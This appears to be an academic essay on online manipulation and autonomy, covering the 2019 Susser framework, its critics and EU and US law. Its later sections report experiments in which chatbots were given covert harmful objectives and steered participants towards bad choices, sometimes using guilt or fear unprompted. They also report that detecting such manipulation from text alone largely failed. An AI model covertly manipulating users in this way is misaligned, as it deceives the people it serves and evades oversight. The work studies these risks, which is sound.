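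Klenk and Hancock's counterexample is an app called Breakthrough. Its creator, Johannes, values autonomy above everything and wants to free people from social convention. The app reminds users of their goals, points out where other people's expectations may have shaped those goals, and prompts users to reconsider. It takes into account each user's motives and what its algorithm classes as good reasons. Cordula, a keen user, stops seeing several old friends because those friendships now seem merely conventional, and she trains for a triathlon. She is content with this. Klenk and Hancock argue that she is autonomous, since she responds to reasons and endorses her motives on reflection, but that she also seems manipulated, because the app's influence on her life is overpowering and illegitimate.

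As they describe it, the app hides very little. Cordula knows what it is for and uses it for that reason. The reminders are visible, and she could easily explain how they changed her mind. By the paper's definition this is open influence, however unhealthy, so the case does not show that hidden influence can leave autonomy intact. It is instead another case against the claim that manipulation must be hidden.

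Klenk and Hancock do not say whether Cordula can tell when a prompt reflects her own goals and when it reflects the algorithm's assessment, and this detail could change the conclusion. If Johannes deliberately disguised the algorithm's low assessment of her friendships as something that followed from her own values, that would be manipulation by the paper's definition, but it would be much less clear that she dropped her friends for reasons of her own.

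Their regress argument is more troubling. When someone endorses an action on reflection, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether those grounds are really hers, and so on without end. Manipulation could have occurred at any step. If autonomy required a history entirely free of manipulation, almost nobody would be autonomous, so any workable theory has to accept that some manipulated people are autonomous.

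The regress is an especially strong objection to Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum because they set such a low standard for reflection. In their martini example, friends secretly post articles about calories. If you learned what they had done, you might still endorse your reasons for staying sober, and so seem to meet the authenticity condition even though your friends had manipulated you.

A more modest claim would survive, that manipulation might always reduce a person's autonomy in the decision it affects without making that person non-autonomous overall. A teenager whose parents trick her into taking up the piano may play at forty for reasons entirely her own, but her parents could still have wronged her at the time. To defend this version, Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would have to add that an autonomous decision requires some understanding of who is trying to shape it, as well as reasons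 one can endorse. Their talk of self-authorship suggests something like this, but their two conditions do not state it. Susser and Grimaldi repeated in 2021 that manipulation deprives people of autonomy, but did not develop the point.

The modest version also withstands an objection that Jongepier and Klenk repeat from several philosophers, that manipulation may enhance autonomy by bringing people's urges into line with what they most want. A family that tricks an addict into treatment still interferes with one decision, even though it may make many later ones freer.

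Other critics of online platforms need not assume a necessary link between manipulation and harm to autonomy. Graff (2025), in *The Right to One's Own Reasons*, argues that platforms can harm autonomy without manipulating anyone. In Graff's example, Alice scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties, grows dissatisfied with her evenings at home, then sees an advertisement for concert tickets and buys two. The platform's algorithm had learned that this sequence makes people like her click, but it is hard to find anyone who intended to exploit her mood. Intentions are difficult to attribute to companies, individual employees may not have foreseen the result, and whether algorithms have intentions is controversial.

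Graff therefore treats such influence as a kind of negligence. It is wrong if it predictably puts people's autonomy at risk and the influencer could have refrained, unless something outweighs the wrong. A friend who happens to invite Alice to the concert while she is feeling low does nothing wrong, because he could not have known. This approach needs only the contingent link that Klenk and Hancock allow. It also avoids having to prove intention, which is an advantage when the influence comes from software that nobody fully understands. The approach is vague, though, because Graff offers warning signs but no firm test for recognising the wrongful cases.

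### Power over whole populations

All these arguments start with one person and one decision. Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, think the most serious problem lies elsewhere. They distinguish interactional objections, about what one party does to another, from structural objections, about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources across a society.

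Their account of manipulation is inspired by the companion article but does not require covertness. They consider manipulation more serious the more likely it is to succeed and the worse the option it leads someone to choose. By this measure, most online advertising is a minor wrong. Any one advertisement will probably fail, and if it succeeds, someone buys a slightly different product. Even a changed vote makes almost no difference to the voter's own life.

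Influence that has only a small chance of changing any one person's behaviour can still have a noticeable effect on a whole population. Benn and Lazar call this stochastic manipulation. A campaign that moves one voter in five hundred moves ten thousand in an electorate of five million, which can decide a close election. The objection is that a few people have this power at all, whichever candidate they favour.

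Benn and Lazar add that belief in manipulation does damage even when the manipulation fails. They ask us to imagine that some fellow citizens might be Cylons, the human-looking robots in the television series *Battlestar Galactica*, which a central controller can reprogram. Nobody could argue in good faith with people who might be under enemy control. Voters who think that platforms control their opponents are in a similar position, and only the platforms know how effective the influence is. It follows that critics who exaggerate the power of targeting add to the mistrust, though Benn and Lazar do not draw this conclusion.

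Susser and colleagues anticipate part of Benn and Lazar's argument. They call autonomy a social and political good, warn that the tools of manipulation are "concentrated in only a few hands", and say that regulation should begin by holding those few to account. But they think manipulation harms elections by reducing individual voters' autonomy, whereas Benn and Lazar can object to a platform's power even if no individual voter has a strong complaint. Benn and Lazar's argument therefore holds up better if personal targeting turns out to have little effect. It also implies that informing users better would not be enough, because a company could keep its power over people who fully understood it.

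However, Benn and Lazar are too quick to play down the wrong done to individuals. They measure it largely by outcomes, but someone who cares about how a decision is made will not accept that a secret influence is trivial just because the resulting purchase was trivial. Their view that online influence seldom works on individuals is also based on research from before conversational AI became widespread.

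### Four remedies and the law

Susser and colleagues describe their proposals as moderate and expect some European readers to find them too mild. They want to be heard in existing policy debates, and they also want policy to strengthen people's autonomy, which takes more than stopping particular abuses.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum would begin by curtailing the surveillance that reveals people's weaknesses. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which was a year old when they wrote, lets companies process personal data only on specified legal grounds. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that Meta's legitimate interests did not entitle it to use people's data for personalised advertising without their consent. About twenty US states have passed general privacy laws, most of which let residents opt out of targeted advertising. Opt-outs require individuals to protect themselves,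 and the companion article argues that people cannot do this if they do not know how companies use their data. Maryland's stricter law limits companies to the data they reasonably need to provide what a customer requested.

The second proposal, to question personalisation, extends their reply to Zuckerberg from advertising to personalised prices and work schedules. The EU's Digital Services Act, fully applicable since February 2024, restricts some of this. Platforms may not use profiling to target advertisements at people they know to be minors, and may not profile anyone for advertising using sensitive data, such as data about health or political opinions. In Europe these rules would forbid the targeting of unhappy teenagers that the Australian newspaper described, and probably the psychiatrist's campaign. The largest platforms must also offer a feed that does not depend on profiling. The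 European Commission's planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to address unfair personalisation in consumer markets, as well as dark patterns and addictive design.

People also need to be more aware of hidden influence, but Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum doubt that privacy notices can achieve this, because short notices omit important information and thorough ones overwhelm readers. To resist manipulation, people would need to know who is influencing them, how and why. The Digital Services Act partly meets this need by requiring platforms to disclose who paid for an advertisement and the main criteria for showing it, though this is still a form of notice.

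Rules on interface design demand less of users. Article 25 of the same Act forbids platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate people, or that otherwise seriously impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. An interface can break this rule without concealing anything, and one of the Article's examples is repeatedly asking users to make a choice they have already made. The prohibition does not apply to practices that EU data protection law or the directive on unfair commercial practices already covers.

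Under California's privacy law, consent that a company obtains through a dark pattern does not count as consent. The law defines a dark pattern as an interface with the substantial effect of subverting or impairing "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice", and Colorado and Connecticut have similar rules. This test is based on effects, so it is closer to Graff's view than to a definition that requires intention. The word "autonomy" is not evidence that the 2019 paper influenced these laws, because a US Senate bill used almost the same phrase two months before the paper appeared.

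Finally, Susser and colleagues ask policymakers to consider social context, because people tolerate more interference when they shop than when they vote. EU law now reflects this difference. Since October 2025, anyone targeting political advertisements online in the EU may use only data collected from the person concerned, with that person's explicit consent to this use, and may not profile people using sensitive data. In response, Google and Meta stopped selling political advertising there. In their companion article, Susser and colleagues expected the workplace to be the next area of dispute. An EU directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026, forbids platforms from processing data about their workers' emotional or psychological state. It would not have stopped Uber from removing the prices from its map, because doing so required no such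 data.

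## Applying the definition to AI systems

Manipulation, as Susser and colleagues defined it in 2019, requires someone to impose an influence intentionally and hide it on purpose. When somebody at Uber decided to remove prices from the drivers' map, one can ask what that person was trying to do. Intention is harder to identify in software that learns from data. Engineers may train a recommender system, which picks the next video or post for each user, to maximise viewing time, and it may learn to steer people in ways that none of the engineers planned. If nobody intended or deliberately hid that influence, it is not manipulation under this definition, however much it changed viewers' choices.

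### Manipulation without intention

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe two ways an AI system could come to manipulate people. A language model may imitate the manipulative people who appear in its training data, which includes novels and web pages. Training may also reward manipulation directly. A recommender rewarded for viewing time could draw people into a long video series, because viewers are reluctant to drop a series after watching hours of it. Companies train chatbots partly on the approval of human raters, and a rater may approve of a wrong answer because it sounds authoritative.

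Carroll and colleagues break manipulation down into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and look for ways to measure each. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if the behaviour increases its reward during training. Researchers can look for incentives with a causal influence diagram. Its nodes represent the system's decisions, relevant facts about the world and the reward, and its arrows run from causes to effects. For example, the system has an incentive to control the user's mood if a path of arrows runs from its decisions through the user's mood to its reward.

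Suppose a recommender shows a user a series of posts and receives a reward for each one. If training maximises each reward separately, the user's later states make no difference. If training maximises the sum of the rewards, the system has an incentive to change the user, because a post that does so now can raise every later reward. In 2023 several large platforms appeared to be considering long-term targets of this kind, partly to reduce clickbait.

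A system may have an incentive and never act on it, so intent is a separate question. For Carroll and colleagues, a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They don't claim that it has a mind. Under one test from the literature, an action is intentional if the system had alternatives and none was better according to its own model of the world. However, researchers often cannot find that model inside a neural network. Another approach is to change how the system's actions affect the world and see whether it adapts its behaviour to keep its influence over people.

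This second approach could provide a substitute for only part of the intention that the 2019 definition requires. A recommender that kept finding new ways to hold people's attention would meet this approach's test, even if hiding its influence did not help it. An investigator would need further evidence to show that the system also hides its influence on purpose, such as a change in its tactics when people notice.

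Covertness is hard to measure too. Asking people whether they were aware of the influence is unreliable, because they may be wrong about what the system did, and some will say yes just because a researcher raised the possibility. Carroll and colleagues suggest measuring how well people understand the system instead. This is a poor substitute, because hardly anyone knows how a search engine ranks its results, yet most searches involve no manipulation.

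Measuring harm requires comparing what happened to people with what would have happened otherwise. For a news feed, the comparison might be a chronological feed, a random one, a competitor's or no feed at all, and choosing among them is a value judgment. Susser and colleagues avoid this difficulty because they think manipulation harms the process of deciding, whatever the outcome.

Carroll and colleagues don't settle on a definition of manipulation, though they think covertness is probably necessary. They argue that an influence people know about is persuasion if they accept it and coercion if they don't. The companion article divides influence the same way, so Gorin's example of the recovering alcoholic counts against their argument too.

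The alternative is to stop requiring intention. Klenk (2024), in *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, discusses software that tests several versions of a web page and automatically adopts the one that sells most. The site's owner may want only more sales and never notice that the winning version contains a dark pattern. Klenk counts this as manipulation because the owner is indifferent to whether the page shows customers any reason to buy. The Cardiff University blog post *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention* (2024) proposes considering all influence that is not accidental. YouTube's recommender keeps people watching because its makers optimised it for engagement, so its influence is not accidental even if nobody intended a particular effect.

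The 2019 definition could adopt this condition and still exclude the weather, because nobody has optimised the weather to change people's moods. Without a change like this, even the term "manipulative practice" does not help, because a practice is manipulative only if it is likely to result in manipulation, which still requires intention.

### What a chatbot can hide

A chatbot can conceal that it is a machine, what objective it is pursuing, or how it is trying to change someone's mind. Klenk points out that the hidden-influence definition has little use for generative AI until someone specifies which of these matters. If an influence is hidden when people don't know what produced it, all unlabelled AI-written text that affects a decision is manipulative, including an accurate summary of train times. If it is hidden when they don't know the psychological mechanism, most advertising is manipulative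 as well.

The companion article's reply about cigarette warnings suggests that an influence is hidden when it violates an assumption people normally rely on. Someone who asks an assistant which fitness tracker to buy assumes that it is trying to help. A secret instruction to promote one brand is therefore a hidden influence, even if everything the assistant says is true. People do not expect to know why one phrasing persuades them more than another, so leaving that unexplained matters less. Whether a chatbot must reveal that it is a machine depends on the setting. The disclosure matters little to someone asking about opening hours, but a great deal to someone who believes that a stranger online has fallen in love with them.

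Klenk argues that the test would still produce false positives, because people make many decisions through mental shortcuts they are not conscious of, and influences that work through these shortcuts are often legitimate. It would also produce false negatives, because some manipulation is obvious. An estate agent may bake cookies before a viewing to make a house smell like a home, and buyers may know why. A "roach motel" is a service so tedious to cancel that customers give up, though they can see what the company is doing.

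The false positives are a limited problem for the original definition, because it also requires someone to hide the influence on purpose. They are a bigger problem if one replaces intention with the broader idea of non-accidental influence. A company that trains a chatbot to write clearly and warmly will influence readers in ways they don't notice, and that influence isn't accidental, but it would be odd to call all of it manipulation.

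As for the false negatives, Susser and colleagues already accepted in 2019 that some dark patterns openly inconvenience users and so aren't manipulation. That is reasonable for the roach motel, which wears customers down without tricking them, but the cookie case is harder to dismiss.

Klenk also doubts that software could recognise manipulation from the wording alone. "You promised to give it to me!" may be part of a guilt trip or a fair complaint, and telling which requires knowing why the speaker chose those words. With a commercial chatbot, that may require knowing about instructions and training that the company keeps private.

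### Experiments with hidden objectives

Researchers can avoid this problem by giving the model its secret objective themselves. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) had 233 people discuss hypothetical decisions with an agent built on GPT-4o. Some chose products, such as a fitness tracker or a weight-loss medication, while others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones, and participants rated all four before and after a conversation of at least ten turns.

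A neutral agent tried to help the participant. A manipulative agent earned 100 points for steering the participant to one particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other harmful options and none for the good one. A third agent had the same objective and a list of psychological tactics.

In the product scenarios, participants shifted towards a harmful option in about 60 per cent of cases with either manipulative agent. With the neutral agent, they did so in 28 per cent of cases according to the study's results section and 36 per cent according to its abstract. In the emotional scenarios, the rate was about 42 per cent with the manipulative agents and 13 per cent with the neutral one. The list of tactics made no significant difference to these rates.

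Most participants found the manipulative agents helpful. In the product scenarios, 13 per cent of those who talked to the simpler manipulative agent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 29 per cent of those whose agent had the list of tactics. Fewer than 10 per cent did so in the emotional scenarios. Sabour and colleagues conclude that people were largely unaware of the manipulation. However, they never asked participants directly whether they suspected anything, and some may have had doubts they didn't mention. The experiment is good evidence that a chatbot with a bad objective can mislead people. But it had no agent that pursued the same harmful objective openly, so it can't show how much of the effect depended on hiding the objective.

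*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a much larger study from Google DeepMind, cites the 2019 paper but takes its framework from a later paper that Susser co-wrote, *A mechanism-based approach to mitigating harms from persuasive generative AI* (El-Sayed and colleagues, 2024). That framework defines manipulation as a kind of persuasion that deliberately gets around or weakens a person's capacity to reason.

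This kind of manipulation need not be hidden. The eight "manipulative cues" that Akbulut and colleagues draw from the 2024 paper include appeals to guilt, appeals to fear and pressure to conform, all of which a chatbot can use openly. Susser co-wrote the 2024 paper, which uses "manipulation" more broadly than the 2019 definition does, but this doesn't prove that Susser has abandoned the earlier definition. Akbulut and colleagues agree with the 2019 paper that manipulation always harms the process of deciding, even when it has no bad outcome, though they also count failed attempts as manipulation.

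The researchers ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India, on public policy, investments and health supplements. For conversations with some participants, they gave Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal and told it to use manipulative cues. For conversations with others, they gave it a covert goal without mentioning the cues, and told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. A comparison group read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, participants could act on their views, for example by signing what they took to be a real petition or giving up part of their bonus.

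On most measures in the policy and investment experiments, both versions of the model influenced people more than the cards did. The results for health were weaker, and the version without instructions to manipulate strengthened people's existing preferences less often than the cards did. In the policy conversations, manipulative cues appeared in 30.3 per cent of the model's replies when the researchers asked for them and in 8.8 per cent when they did not. Yet the two versions did not differ significantly in how much they influenced people on policy.

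The 8.8 per cent figure is relevant to the question of intention. The researchers chose the model's goal in those conversations, but nobody told it to use guilt or fear, so that method came from the model.

People's beliefs tended to change less when the model appealed to guilt and fear, and more when it maligned other groups. This fits the 2019 paper's remark that even people who regard open guilt trips as manipulative usually concede that guilt trips work better when concealed. The finding is only a correlation, though, and the model may have turned to guilt when a participant was already resisting.

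More basically, the measures of influence don't distinguish people who changed their minds because of a good argument from people whom the model manipulated, as Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge. Because the comparison group read cards, some of the difference between the groups may also come simply from having a conversation.

### Revealing the influence

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, come closer to testing the 2019 account. They define AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective hidden from them, and they tested what happens when an interface called DISARM reveals that objective. In their experiment, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they chose from a short list. The chatbot had a harmful hidden objective, such as pushing someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions.

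About half of the participants used DISARM. After the third reply, a notice warned them that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a label under each manipulative reply named the type of pressure. They could click to see the relevant phrase, an explanation of the tactic and the hidden incentive it might serve.

Participants rated their agreement with a statement on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. Those without DISARM moved an average of 15.3 points towards the view the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with it. People with DISARM also thought the advice was more biased, rating its bias 5.6 out of 7, compared with 4.3 among those without it.

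Susser and colleagues claim that once people know about an influence, it becomes a regular part of how they decide, so they can allow for it. The main result supports this claim. The remaining shift of 3.3 points is weak evidence against it, because the chatbot had already given three replies before the notice appeared. The study also had no harmless chatbot for comparison, and people may change their views a little after any conversation.

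Other results suggest that people only partly correct for an influence they know about. DISARM reduced people's trust in the chatbot more than it reduced their intention to act on its advice. Of the messages DISARM users wrote, 40.5 per cent contained no resistance and only 4.6 per cent challenged the chatbot's motives, although people can discount a source without saying so.

At the end, the researchers told everyone the hidden objective. Those who had used DISARM still thought worse of the advice than those who had only just found out. Learning about an influence afterwards may therefore help less than learning about it at the time, although DISARM users had also seen the tactics explained.

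The 2019 paper's proposal to promote understanding also rests on the claim that merely notifying people of manipulation will not neutralise it. The experiment is consistent with this but can't confirm it, because every DISARM user received explanations along with the notice. An earlier round of interviews illustrates the difference. One person had sensed that the chatbot "was trying to push me, but I didn't know how", and found that the labels made it clearer.

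The small virtual-reality study by Wei and colleagues came closer to testing notice alone, and it found that disclosure did not clearly weaken the effect on opinions. Together, the two studies give the claim some support, but they differ in too many ways for a firm conclusion.

DISARM also had access to the plan the chatbot wrote before each reply, which no ordinary user would have, and took its labels from that plan. When two of the researchers labelled 100 replies from the text alone, they agreed only moderately. A language model doing the same job hardly agreed with them, scoring between 0.01 and 0.11 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. These results support Klenk's doubts about detecting manipulation from wording. They also mean that, for now, an interface like this would need the cooperation of the company whose chatbot it labels.

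### The EU's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative systems. The ban took effect on 2 February 2025, and the European Commission published guidelines on it two days later, according to the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur's page *Prohibited practices*. Article 5(1)(a) covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities. Both provisions differ from the 2019 definition on every main point.

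| | 2019 definition | Article 5(1)(a) | Article 5(1)(b) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness | The target is unaware of the influence and could not easily discover it | Usually absent, but the ban can cover people who are aware and cannot resist | Irrelevant |
| Intention | Necessary | The objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough | The objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough |
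| Vulnerability | The usual means, though not strictly necessary | Not necessary | Necessary, and due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation |
| Harm | Harm to the process of deciding, which is always present | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |

The EU AI Act is broader than the paper's definition on awareness and intention. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, the Commission regards subliminal techniques as inherently covert, but the ban also covers people who know about such a technique and still can't resist it. That might protect someone like Klenk's Zaire, who saw through the baby advertisements but began to waver anyway.

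Although the word "purposefully" seems to require intention, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) reported that the Commission's guidelines do not require any human to have intended to deceive, as long as the system uses the manipulative techniques. The ban could therefore apply to a system that learned those techniques by itself, which the 2019 definition does not cover.

The Act is much narrower on harm. Most of what Susser and colleagues worried about was routine, and little of it would count as significant harm. Steering someone to the wrong fitness tracker probably would not count either. Akbulut and colleagues chose to study harms below the legal threshold, partly because small harms to many individuals may add up to a large one for society. Article 5(1)(a) also applies only if the technique causes people to make a decision they would not otherwise have made, a condition the companion article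 rejects.

Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, commented on the European Parliament's draft of these provisions, which listed "known or predicted personality traits" among the vulnerabilities that systems may not exploit. They wanted to add other stable psychological traits, such as suggestibility. The final Article 5(1)(b) leaves out personality. It can cover a system that exploits someone's debts, but a system that exploits an anxious temperament would have to fall under Article 5(1)(a).

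Franklin and colleagues also warned against tying manipulation too closely to covertness. They considered covertness a good proxy because more of it will on average mean more manipulation. But they thought that relying on it could backfire, because people sometimes know that someone is manipulating them, as with guilt trips. The criticism is fair, but they don't fully follow it in their own proposal. They would identify purposefully manipulative techniques by looking for a system that is rewarded for influencing people, does so intentionally and acts in a "highly covert" way, which would exclude guilt trips.

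The Act's final wording leaves room for open manipulation, but how much depends on interpretation. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, authorities must assess systems case by case, and the EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret Article 5.
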